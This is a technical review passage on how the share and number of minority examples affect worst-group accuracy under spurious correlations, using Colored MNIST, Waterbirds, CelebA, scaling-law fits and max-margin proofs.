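In a set of 1,000 training images with $e = 10\%$, colour matches the label in 900 images and not in the other 100. A model that predicts from colour gets all of the 900 right and none of the 100, so its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that predicts from shape gets three quarters of each group right, 675 and 75, for a total of 750. With $e = 30\%$, the colour model gets 700 right, while the shape model gets 525 of the 700 majority images and 225 of the 300 minority images. The shape model's total is still 750, but it is now the higher of the two, and its average and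 worst-group accuracy are both 75%.

| Minority fraction $e$ | Chance that shape is right in a conflict | Average, training mix | Worst group | Balanced test set | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 15% | 35% | 85% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 43% | 80% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 56% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

This is a strict threshold, because worst-group accuracy jumps from 0% to 75% at a single minority fraction. Average accuracy on the training mix doesn't jump, but declines from 100% at $e = 0$ to 75% at $e = 25\%$ and then stays there. A researcher who tracked only the average would therefore see a change in slope rather than a jump. The jump is 75 points for the worst group, 65 on a test set with reversed colours and 25 on a balanced one.

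The derivation describes the best predictor, which a trained network may not find. Near the threshold, a network gains little by finding it. At $e = 24\%$, following colour beats following shape by only one percentage point. The evidence for shape also builds up gradually, as the second column of the table shows, and becomes a jump only when the predictor has to choose between the two classes.

Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made the label correlate more strongly with colour than with the digit, so any method that only minimizes training error will tend to use colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculates what standard training would learn from the two training sets. The resulting predictor is wrong 90% of the time on reversed colours, which agrees with the table. Standard training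 on the original Colored MNIST therefore finds the best rule for its training data, but that rule does poorly on the test set.

A trained network can come close to these values. In the main comparison by Jo and colleagues, with 25% of labels flipped and a minority fraction of 20%, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 3.4% and an average of 12.9% on reversed colours, compared with 0% and 10% for the best predictor. Group DRO reached 73.1% and 74.8%, close to the 75% limit for predicting from shape.

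The threshold also explains why group DRO and similar methods work here. If every group counts equally, $e$ is effectively 50%, and shape is the best predictor for the reweighted data. Full balance isn't necessary. Jo and colleagues weight training images by how well they match a reference set, and the mean weights they report for each group give the minority examples about 41% of the total weight, which is above the 25% threshold. Their method reached 72.5% worst-group accuracy.

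### What colour has to follow

Flipping a quarter of the labels creates the threshold only if colour follows the flipped labels. In the original version, a 3 whose label has been flipped to the upper class usually has the upper class's colour. Colour therefore carries information about the flips that shape does not, which is why it can predict the label better than shape can.

Now suppose that colour follows the true digit instead, disagreeing with it in a share $c$ of images, and that the flips happen independently afterwards. Shape still contradicts the final label in a share $\eta$. Colour contradicts it in a share

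$$c(1-\eta) + (1-c)\eta = \eta + c\,(1-2\eta),$$

which is larger than $\eta$ for any $c$ above zero, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With 25% flips and $c = 10\%$, for instance, colour is wrong in 30% of images and shape in 25%. Qiao and Low prove this as a general proposition: with noise that is independent of colour, a classifier that uses the core feature is never less accurate in expectation than one that uses the spurious feature. The 25% threshold disappears.

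*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes both arrangements, although its purpose was to compare how much data two training methods need. It defines three variants of Colored MNIST with the same nominal settings of 10%, 20% and 90%. In one, the label depends on the image in the same way in every environment and only the mixture of digits and colours changes, so shape remains the best guide at any minority fraction. In the other two, the link between image and label changes between training and testing, as in the original Colored MNIST. All three fit the description "colour agrees with the label in 90% of training images", but two of them may call for opposite predictions.

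### How trained networks respond to label noise

If the best predictor always favours shape when noise is independent of colour, any harm from such noise must come from finite data. Qiao and Low analyse how this happens in a linear classifier with core features, spurious features and many irrelevant ones. The classifier can use the irrelevant features to memorize individual examples, fitting them without learning anything that applies to others. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorized example makes the weights larger.

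A classifier that relies on the core features has to memorize the mislabeled examples, $n\eta$ out of $n$. One that relies on the spurious features has to memorize every example whose label disagrees with them. With a minority fraction of $p$, this is $n(p + (1-2p)\eta)$, so the core features save

$$n\,p\,(1-2\eta)$$

memorized examples. The theorem states that the classifier based on spurious features has the smaller weights if the core features are costlier to use by more than this saving is worth.

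With 1,000 training examples, a minority fraction of 1% and no label noise, a model has to memorize no examples if it uses the core features and 10 if it uses the spurious ones. With 25% noise, it has to memorize 250 or 255 examples, respectively, a difference of only five. If the extra difficulty of learning the core features equals that of memorizing seven examples, the model uses the core features without noise but the spurious ones with it. The difference grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the problem should fade as the training set grows.

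The theorem compares only two extreme classifiers, and Qiao and Low remark that a classifier mixing core and spurious features may have smaller weights than either. Their simulation suggests that training finds such mixtures. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 points with a minority fraction of 1%, and made the core and spurious features equally informative on their own. Without noise, the model made almost no test errors on the minority groups. As noise increased, the error rate on these groups gradually rose, and the boundary between the classes gradually tilted towards the spurious features. Larger training sets reduced the errors.

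Qiao and Low also varied the noise on Colored MNIST, with a small convolutional network and 5,000 training steps. They say colour alone is 85% accurate on the training set, with 25% noise as the default, which is possible only if colour follows the flipped labels, as in the original dataset. The rule $e > \eta$ then applies to their experiment too, so the two explanations overlap here. With $e$ fixed at 15%, the best predictor changes from shape to colour when noise passes 15%.

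The table compares their results with two calculated curves, which assume that the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. One curve is for the best predictor, and the other is for a classifier that has memorized all the training data and gives each new digit the label of a random training digit of the same shape class and colour.

| Flipped labels | Best predictor | Memorizing classifier | Standard training, measured | Mislabeled training examples fitted |
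|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | n/a |
| 5% | 95% | 75% | 89.2% | 26.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 77.8% | 31.7% |
| 15% | 85% or 10% (a tie) | 48% | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| 25% | 10% | 33% | 39.5% | 74.5% |

Measured accuracy falls across the whole range of label noise, without a sudden change at 15%. It falls by 1.6 points per percentage point of noise between 0% and 5%, by 2.3 and 2.9 in the next two intervals, and by 2.4 in the last, where the best predictor's accuracy would have dropped to 10%. The decline begins long before the best predictor changes, and at 25% noise the network is still far more accurate than one that used only colour.

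Memorization would explain both. At 5% noise the network had fitted about a quarter of the mislabeled examples, and its accuracy was closer to that of the best predictor. At 25% noise it had fitted three quarters of them, and its accuracy was close to that of the memorizing classifier, whose curve is smooth. This is an inference from the table, but it means only part of the fall supports the finite-data theory. At 5% and 10% noise the best predictor still uses shape, so the shortfall there must come from finite data and training. At 25% noise colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so finite data and training aren't needed to explain why a network uses colour.

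The choice of settings probably also raised the measured values. Qiao and Low tried 20 settings in each of three trials and picked the best on a small validation set with reversed colours, which favours settings that rely less on colour. This may partly explain why they measured 39.5% at a minority fraction of 15% while Jo and colleagues list only 12.9% at 20%, even though the larger minority fraction alone should give higher accuracy. The lower figure may also come from a different training recipe, since Jo and colleagues took baseline figures from earlier papers where they could.

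Label noise harmed the worst group less selectively on photographs than on Colored MNIST. Qiao and Low divided the Waterbirds training images into two environments with different minority fractions and flipped 0, 10 or 25% of the training labels. With standard training on a pretrained ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% without noise to 64.6% at 10% noise and 50.4% at 25%, while average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 73.5% and 55.7%. The gap between them was 8.8 points without noise, 8.9 at 10% and 5.3 at 25%, when both accuracies were approaching chance. If noise had made the network depend more on backgrounds, the gap should have widened. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining and early stopping limit memorization on these datasets, and that the spurious feature may be harder to learn there than a digit's colour.

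### Standard training on clean labels

Without flipped labels, shape identifies the class of every digit except the occasional illegible one. The best predictor uses shape at any minority fraction above zero, so any fall in accuracy at low fractions comes from finite data and the way networks train.

Liu and colleagues report the most useful sweep of this kind. Their network was a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolutions) with three hidden layers. Their table gives the ratio of minority to majority examples, so 5% means the minority share is 4.8%. Each figure is the mean accuracy over all groups. All figures except those for logit correction come from a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues, which used the same set-up.

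| Training | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.2% | 52.1% | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 63.1% | 68.8% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Just train twice | 53.0% | 62.9% | 74.2% | 84.0% |
| Learning from failure | 52.5% | 61.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| Disentangled feature augmentation | 65.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Logit correction | 71.3% | 82.3% | 86.2% | 91.2% |

Accuracy with standard training rose 17 points when the ratio doubled from 0.5% to 1%, 14 points from 1% to 2%, and about 12 points per doubling from 2% to 5%. The gain per percentage point of the ratio fell much faster, from 34 to 14 to 5 points. As on Waterbirds, the curve looks abrupt on a linear axis and nearly straight on a logarithmic one.

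A smooth formula with a single adjustable constant describes all four values. With the minority ratio $p$ in percent,

$$A(p) = 10 + 90\,\frac{p}{p+1.2}$$

starts at 10%, the score of a classifier that uses only colour, and approaches 100%. It misses the measured values by at most 1.3 points, less than the reported spread between runs at the three lower ratios (about 3 points). Half of the rise is complete at 1.2%, compared with about 2% for the formulas that fit the Waterbirds and CelebA sweeps. Four points can't rule out a small jump, and nothing in the table covers the range between 0 and 0.5%, where accuracy has already risen by some 25 points. But the measured part of the curve gives no reason to suspect a threshold.

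These figures are balanced means, which are closer to worst-group accuracy here than on a two-colour dataset because 90 of the 100 groups (ten digits by ten colours) consist of minority examples. If $A$ is the balanced mean and the majority groups are no less accurate than the others, the average accuracy on minority examples lies between $(A-10)/0.9$ and $A$. For standard training, that is between 28 and 35% at the lowest ratio and between 80 and 82% at the highest. Accuracy on the worst single group must be lower, but it would be hard to measure. A test set of 10,000 digits has only about 100 images per group, so an accuracy of 80% has a sampling error of ±8 points, and the minimum over 90 such groups would depend as much on chance as on the classifier.

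A shortage of data only partly explains the low values at 0.5%. Group DRO scored 28 points higher than standard training on the same images. Logit correction, which adjusts the network's outputs for the estimated size of each group and blends minority images with others, scored 36 points higher. The few minority examples therefore contained much information about shape that standard training didn't use. At 5%, group DRO's advantage had shrunk to two points and logit correction's to nine.

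The same table includes a second dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each of ten kinds of object usually appears with its own type of image corruption. At the same four ratios, standard training scored 23.1, 25.8, 30.1 and 39.4%. Accuracy rose by 16 points, mostly above the 2% ratio, compared with 47 points on Colored MNIST. Objects are harder to recognise than digits even without a shortcut, and Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for this dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. It does show that the fast rise around 1% on Colored MNIST doesn't occur on every dataset.

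### A clean two-class sweep

Jo and colleagues ran a sweep and reported true worst-group accuracy. They removed all label noise from their two-class version of Colored MNIST, kept the other settings the same, and varied the minority fraction from 20% down to 1%. Their reweighting method had the following accuracies, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

| Minority fraction | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group error |
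|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 4.9% |

When the minority fraction falls by a factor of twenty, the error only triples. Worst-group accuracy does not drop sharply near a minority fraction of 25%, as expected with clean labels. It stays above 95% even at fractions of 20% and below, where the best predictor in the noisy version would rely on colour. With a training set of 30,000 images, the lowest fraction still provides about 300 minority examples.

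The sweep has no row for standard training, so it doesn't show how steep that curve would be. The 52.1% that standard training scored at 1% in the ten-digit sweep can't fill the gap, because that network had to tell ten classes apart and started from random weights or something close to them, whereas Jo and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Their method also weighted the training images using minority examples from a separate validation set of 10,000 images, half of which break the link between colour and class. At a minority fraction of 1%, these examples outnumbered the minority examples in training by more than sixteen to one. The network never trained on them directly, but Jo and colleagues also used the validation set to select the final model.

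## Whether the share or the number of minority examples matters

One percent of a 30,000-digit training set is 300 counterexamples, more than Waterbirds has at 5%. Five percent of Waterbirds is 240 images, while 5% of a dataset the size of CelebA is 8,139. If a network needs a certain number of counterexamples to learn the core feature, a 5% share gives it far more to learn from in the larger dataset. If learning depends instead on the ratio of examples that fit the shortcut to those that contradict it, a 5% share is equivalent in both.

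Varying the minority share at a fixed training set size can't show whether the share or the number of minority examples matters. On Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images, going from 5% to 20% raises the minority count from 240 to 959 and lowers the majority count from 4,555 to 3,836. Any of these three changes could affect worst-group accuracy. Separating their effects requires varying the training set size at a fixed share, or the share at a fixed minority count.

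### A scaling law with two counts

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied the mix of two groups and the total size separately. On each of five datasets they first kept the total fixed and tried 25 mixes, from none of one group to none of the other. They then added 99 combinations with other totals, fixing the ratio of the groups at 1:8, 1:4, 1:2 or 1:1 and shrinking the training set in steps to 1 or 2% of its full size. Ten random seeds for each of the 124 combinations gave 1,240 models per dataset. To these they fitted

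$$L_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{p_g}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{q_g}} + \delta_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples from that group, $n$ is the total number, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that remains however much data there is. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group itself, and the second what it can learn from anybody. In a linear model where two groups share a slope but have different intercepts, for instance, every example helps to estimate the slope, but only a group's own examples help with its intercept.

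| Dataset and label | Group | $\sigma$ | $p$ | $\tau$ | $q$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 photographs: moves by air or land | Animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0 | n/a | 0.001 |
| | Vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0 | n/a | 0.001 |
| ISIC skin lesions: malignant or benign | Aged 55 and over | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| | Under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Goodreads book reviews: rating | History | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
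| | Fantasy | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Online courses: certificate earned | Secondary education or less | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0 |
| | More than secondary | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Adult census data: income above $50,000 | Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 |
| | Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 CIFAR-4 training images show animals. The law predicts an error rate on animals of $1.9^2 \times 500^{-0.47} + 0.001$, or 19.6%. With 1,000 animals it predicts 14.1%. Each doubling removes 28% of the first term, because $2^{-0.47} = 0.72$. Since $\tau$ is zero for this dataset, the predicted error depends on the number of animal images and not on their share. It is 19.6% for 500 animals whether they make up 5% of 10,000 images or 25% of 2,000.

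For skin lesions of patients under 55, the total size of the training set matters more. The loss is the chance that the model ranks a random benign lesion above a random malignant one. With 409 such patients among 4,092 photographs, the law gives a loss of 6.2%. Doubling the number of these patients without changing the total lowers the loss to 5.9%, while doubling the whole training set and keeping their share at 10% lowers it to 5.3%.

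Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values for these parameters can fit the data, and an experiment on the book reviews suggests the range is wide. They fitted the law to 5,000 reviews and used it to choose the best mix for a training set of 40,000. Across ten samples of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

The CIFAR-4 fit also leaves out every training set with fewer than 500 images of the group in question. With 10,000 training images in total, this excludes all shares below 5%, where the Waterbirds curve is steepest. Average loss on CIFAR-4 rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the training set, as it would under a smooth power law.

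### Why a shortcut changes the arithmetic

CIFAR-4 has no shortcut. Half of the animals are birds and half are horses, and half of the vehicles are planes and half are cars, so knowing that something is an animal doesn't help predict whether it moves by air or land. The experiment therefore tests only group imbalance. In the skin-lesion and census data, the group does predict the label somewhat (31% of the older patients' lesions are malignant, against 8% of the younger patients'), but changing the mix of groups doesn't change the label proportions within each group. A Waterbirds sweep does change the label proportions within each background.

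In the law, extra majority examples can improve minority accuracy or leave it unchanged, because neither term can grow with $n$. When a model can use a shortcut, they can reduce it. In their 2020 analysis of linear models, Sagawa and colleagues write an example's score as the sum of a core part, a spurious part and noise, and the spurious part has the wrong sign in the minority group. Training on majority examples favors a larger spurious weight because it raises their scores. With a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0.5, a typical majority example scores 1.5 and a typical minority example 0.5, so both are classified correctly. If the spurious weight rises to 1.5, the majority example scores 2.5, but the minority example scores −0.5 and is misclassified.

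Rolf and colleagues found a similar result by accident. One source of their skin-lesion photographs, the SONIC study, contains only benign lesions, and its pictures are easy to recognise by their coloured dots. It supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When they left it out, the chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5% on the other sources. The dots are an obvious candidate for a shortcut, but the larger share of malignant lesions could also explain the gain. They excluded SONIC from the data used to fit the scaling law.

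### Groups that do not respond at all

More examples of a group don't always help that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on part of each of four datasets, then fine-tuned it on 11 training sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy and averaged the slopes of the two groups. When they fine-tuned the whole network, increasing a group's share from 0 to 100% raised its accuracy by an average of 12.9 points when skin-lesion photographs were grouped by source, and 9.4 points when online comments were grouped by whether they mention sexual orientation. For chest X-rays, the average gain was 3.4 points when they were grouped by the angle of the picture and 0.4 when grouped by the patient's sex. A random split of the skin-lesion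 data, which should have no effect, had a slope of −1.0, so a slope of about one point means little on that dataset.

They also tried to fit the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, but the parameter estimates were unreliable. For male patients in the X-ray data, the estimate of $\sigma$ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647, and the exponent reached its upper limit of 2. This would be expected if the loss hardly changes with $n_g$, because the law's first term is then close to zero and almost any exponent fits.

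None of three familiar explanations for the differences between groups held on all three real datasets. A group's rarity in the base model's training data had no significant correlation with the response on any of them. Unbalanced labels in the group had a significant correlation with the response only on the online comments. The base model's accuracy on the group had one on the comments and the X-rays, but not on the skin lesions.

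Alloula and colleagues propose another predictor, the separation of the two groups inside the network. They take the activations just before the final layer and compare the groups among examples with the same label. Their measure is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_S |\mu(S)-\nu(S)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ assign to any region $S$ of activation space. It is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A network that represents men's and women's X-rays identically, given the diagnosis, can learn about women from men.

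They support this with a bound for two classifiers that share the same fixed activations and differ only in the final layer, because they were fine-tuned on different group mixes. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, a group's accuracy differs between the two classifiers by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the difference in their overall accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and equal overall accuracy, the group's accuracy differs by at most ten percentage points. The bound requires both groups to have the same mix of labels at test time. Otherwise, a classifier that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" could have equal overall accuracy but differ by 80 points on a group that is 90% "yes". Most of the experiments avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally.

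In their digit experiment, the label is even or odd, and each digit is red or green regardless of its label. Accuracy on red digits barely depended on how many were in the fine-tuning set, but accuracy on digits above five fell sharply when they became scarce. The distance between high and low digits was about twice that between red and green ones. Across the real datasets, the distance between groups also correlated with how strongly accuracy responded to the group makeup of the training data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. Pushing the groups together during the base model's training cut the distance by about 13% and reduced the accuracy slope from 0.01 to zero, a tiny change in the expected direction.

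The share of a colour makes almost no difference on this version of Colored MNIST because colour and label are independent. The experiment concerns group imbalance, as do those on the other attributes, and Alloula and colleagues describe these shifts as non-spurious. They found that separation stayed about the same whatever the mix, which they attribute to the absence of a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, separation probably would change with the mix, because a network trained on few counterexamples may encode the background more strongly. Separation would then be partly a result of the minority share and couldn't simply predict its effect. The 11 shares are also too widely spaced for the present question, because none falls between 0 and 10%.

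### Holding one of the counts fixed

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, studied spurious correlation by keeping every training image that follows the correlation and adding $N$ images in which label and attribute are independent. The number of majority images therefore does not fall as the minority grows. Some of the added images follow the correlation by chance. On dSprites, a set of drawings with three shapes and three colours, about a third do, so $N = 10$ adds roughly seven counterexamples.

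This design still raises the count and the share together, but the training procedure partly separates them. Training for the baseline network samples rare combinations of label and attribute more often, to even out their frequencies. To the extent that this works, the share of counterexamples during training is the same at every $N$, and only the number of distinct ones varies. A curve over $N$ from this set-up therefore measures the effect of the count, and isn't directly comparable with a curve from standard training.

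Wiles and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on group imbalance, in which some attribute values (such as blue shapes) had only $N$ images and the attribute was not correlated with the label. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best against imbalance, while generating new images by changing the attribute of existing ones worked best against spurious correlation. This suggests that having few blue shapes is a different problem from having few shapes whose colour breaks the correlation with the label, even at the same $N$.

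The opposite design keeps the small group the same size and adds to the large one. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, took 100 tumour images from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue scans from several hospitals, and added between 100 and 3,000 images without tumours. The spurious feature was the hospital, and one hospital supplied 90% of the tumour images and 10% of the others. Accuracy averaged over the four groups was lowest with 100 tumour-free images, rose as they added more, and fell again at 3,000.

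The added images belong to the majority class, but a tenth of them contradict the shortcut, so this result doesn't prove that majority examples are harmless up to a point. Counterexamples make up 10% of the training set throughout, while their number grows from 20 to 310. The rise therefore fits the view that the number matters when the share is constant. But the rarest group, tumours without the hospital feature, has ten images in every version, so its share falls from 5% to 0.3%, and an average over groups can't show how accuracy on that group changed. Hackstein and Bender attribute the drop at 3,000 to severe class imbalance, even though their training balanced the classes within each batch.

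Their main results allow a cleaner comparison, but only for class imbalance, because they removed the hospital feature from Camelyon17. The other two columns use CelebA photographs with smiling or gender as the label. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Minority and majority class | Minority share | Camelyon17 | Smiling | Gender |
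|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | 9.1% | 86.9% | 77.2% | 82.3% |
| 200 and 2,000 | 9.1% | 92.0% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| 100 and 3,000 | 3.2% | 85.3% | 74.9% | 78.3% |

Doubling both classes raised worst-group accuracy by 4.4 to 7.3 points without changing the minority share. When only the majority class was tripled, which left the number of minority examples unchanged, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.0 points. Both the share and the number matter, and the number matters more in these comparisons.

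### Reading the three benchmarks by count

In theory, whether the share or the number matters depends on the version of Colored MNIST. With flipped labels, the share matters, because the best predictor switches from colour to shape at a certain share, and adding more digits at the same share doesn't change that threshold. For example, if the share is 15% and a quarter of the labels are flipped, a larger training set only makes it clearer that colour is the better predictor. With clean labels, Qiao and Low's linear analysis suggests that the number matters, because a classifier that uses the core feature doesn't have to memorize the counterexamples, and this benefit grows with their number.

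The Waterbirds results are compatible with worst-group error depending on the number of minority images. When Ghaznavi and colleagues varied that number and kept the majority nearly fixed, the error in percent was close to $126\,m^{-0.32}$ for $m$ minority images, so each doubling of $m$ removed about a fifth of the error. This formula is within two percentage points of the measured error at all five nonzero values of $m$. A formula based on the share would fit about as well, because the number and the share rose almost in step.

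A comparison across datasets suggests instead that the share matters. The smooth curves fitted earlier reach half of their total rise at 2% on Ghaznavi and colleagues' smaller version of Waterbirds, 2% of the blond class on CelebA and a ratio of 1.2% on Colored MNIST with clean labels. These correspond to about 35 birds (this version has only some 1,730 majority images), 370 blond men and, if the training set had all 60,000 digits, 700 digits. The shares are close even though the counts differ by a factor of twenty, which would be an odd coincidence if only the count mattered. But the bird network was pretrained on ImageNet and the digit network wasn't, so the digit network may have needed more examples for that reason. Three fitted curves are also weak evidence for a general rule.

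Three Waterbirds training sets could directly test whether the share or the number matters: 240 minority examples among 4,795 images, 60 among 1,199, and 240 among 1,199. The first two have the same share, and the first and third have the same number. If worst-group accuracy were no higher with the third set than with the first, the 3,596 extra majority images would be harmless, and these sweeps should plot accuracy against the number of minority examples. If it were much higher, the share would matter even when the number is fixed, and discarding majority images could improve worst-group accuracy.

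## Simulations and proofs about thresholds

With synthetic data, researchers can set the minority fraction, the number of examples and the clarity of each feature separately, and can calculate how well an ideal classifier would do. Sagawa and colleagues used such data in 2020 to study when a model that fits every training example relies on the spurious feature. Their proof and several later ones contain conditions on the minority fraction, some of which look like thresholds.

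### A synthetic dataset with two noisy features

Each of the 3,000 training points has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either +1 or −1. The attribute equals the label in the majority groups and is its opposite in the minority groups. The input consists of 100 core values and 100 spurious values, drawn from

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\ \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\ \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 I).$$

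Each core value is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and each spurious value is the attribute plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$. Sagawa and colleagues call $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2/\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$ the spurious-core information ratio. If the ratio is high, the input reveals the attribute more clearly than the label.

The default settings in the simulations were a minority fraction of 10%, a core variance of 100 and a spurious variance of 1. The average of a point's 100 core values has a variance of 1 around the label, so a classifier that uses only the core values gets at least 15.9% of points wrong. The average of the spurious values has a variance of only 0.01, so it identifies the attribute almost perfectly.

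The model was a reweighted logistic regression on random combinations of the inputs, and the number of combinations set its size. A model too small to fit all the training points had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. Worst-group error leveled off at about 55% for very large models, although their average error was lower. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious values with noise centered on zero, an overparameterized model did best on the worst group too, so the spurious feature was causing the large models' high worst-group error.

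They then varied the two properties of the data, the majority fraction and the information ratio. A higher majority fraction raised worst-group error in both small and large models, but more in the large ones. When the groups were the same size, the overparameterized models did better than all the smaller ones. To vary the information ratio, they changed the spurious variance and kept the core variance at 100, which keeps the best possible worst-group error the same. As the ratio rose, small models changed little while large models got worse, but the large models did worse than the small ones only at ratios of 1 or more.

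At some majority fraction, large models go from being better than small ones to being worse. This crossover isn't a threshold in worst-group accuracy, because two smooth curves can cross. Sagawa and colleagues describe harm that grows with the majority fraction, and they don't describe a jump.

### The max-margin classifier and memorization

Their explanation is that a model which has to fit every training example tends towards the solution that memorizes the fewest. To prove a version of this, they simplified the data to one core value, one spurious value and $N$ values of pure noise, and used a linear classifier with weights $w$. An example's margin is $y(w\cdot x)$, which is positive if the classifier gets the example right. The max-margin classifier is

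$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y^{(i)}(w\cdot x^{(i)}),$$

the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin on the training set is as large as possible. Up to scale, it is also the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Any vector with such margins is called a separator, so the max-margin classifier is the separator with the smallest norm.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this classifier, with or without reweighting, if a linear classifier can fit all the training data. The proof therefore covers both cases.

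The noise values make memorization possible. The classifier's weights on them can be written as a sum over the training examples, $\sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)}$. If $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Changing $\alpha^{(i)}$ by $\delta$ therefore changes the score of example $i$ by about $\delta\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and has almost no effect on the score of any other training or test example. Sagawa and colleagues define an example as memorized if $|\alpha^{(i)}|$ is at least $\gamma^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ for a chosen constant $\gamma$. Memorizing an example adds about $(\alpha^{(i)})^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weights.

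Now consider a separator that ignores the core value and gives the spurious value a weight of 1.3125. The proof assumes that the spurious value is very clear, within 0.2 of $a$ for every training example. A majority example then has a margin of at least $0.8\times1.3125 = 1.05$ and needs no memorization. A minority example may have a margin as low as $-1.2\times1.3125 = -1.575$. Memorizing it with $\alpha^{(i)}\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 2.61$ (times the label's sign) lifts the margin to 1.035, which leaves room for small corrections. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples, the squared norm is about

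$$1.72 + 6.81\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

A separator that doesn't use the spurious value has to memorize some majority examples too, because the core value is noisy in every group. In some of these examples the core value has the wrong sign, and in others it is too small to give a margin of 1. A larger core weight raises the margin of the second kind but lowers that of the first. Whatever the weight, the separator has to memorize a constant share of all $n$ training examples, so its squared norm is at least $\gamma_3 n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ for some positive constant $\gamma_3$.

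When minority examples are rare enough, a separator that relies on the spurious feature and memorizes every minority example has a smaller norm than one that memorizes a constant share of all training examples.

### Why the norm bounds don't locate a switch

Sagawa and colleagues state the first bound as $\gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2 n_{\min}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, where the numbers above correspond to $\gamma_1^2 = 1.72$ and $\gamma_2 = 6.81$. The spurious separator is certain to have the smaller norm if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound:

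$$\gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2 n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} < \frac{\gamma_3 n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
\frac{n_{\min}}{n} < \frac{\gamma_3}{\gamma_2} - \frac{\gamma_1^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\gamma_2 n}.$$

Under the theorem's conditions, the last term is less than one in a million, so the guarantee holds for minority fractions below about $\gamma_3/\gamma_2$.

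This ratio is not the point where the classifier switches features, as a simple case shows. Suppose that the core variance is 1, the spurious value is exactly +1 or −1, the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and the training set is large. The core-only separator with the smallest norm then has a squared norm of $0.46\,n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, so $\gamma_3 = 0.46$ and the guarantee holds for minority fractions below 6.8%.

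But the spurious separator in the proof is wasteful. Let $p$ be the minority fraction and $u$ the spurious weight. A majority example falls short of a margin of 1 by $1-u$ and a minority example by $1+u$, so memorization costs

$$\left[(1-p)(1-u)^2 + p(1+u)^2\right]\frac{n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The minimum is $4p(1-p)\,n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, reached at $u = 1-2p$. With this separator, the tie is at 13.3% instead of 6.8%, so the guaranteed range nearly doubles even though the trained classifier is the same.

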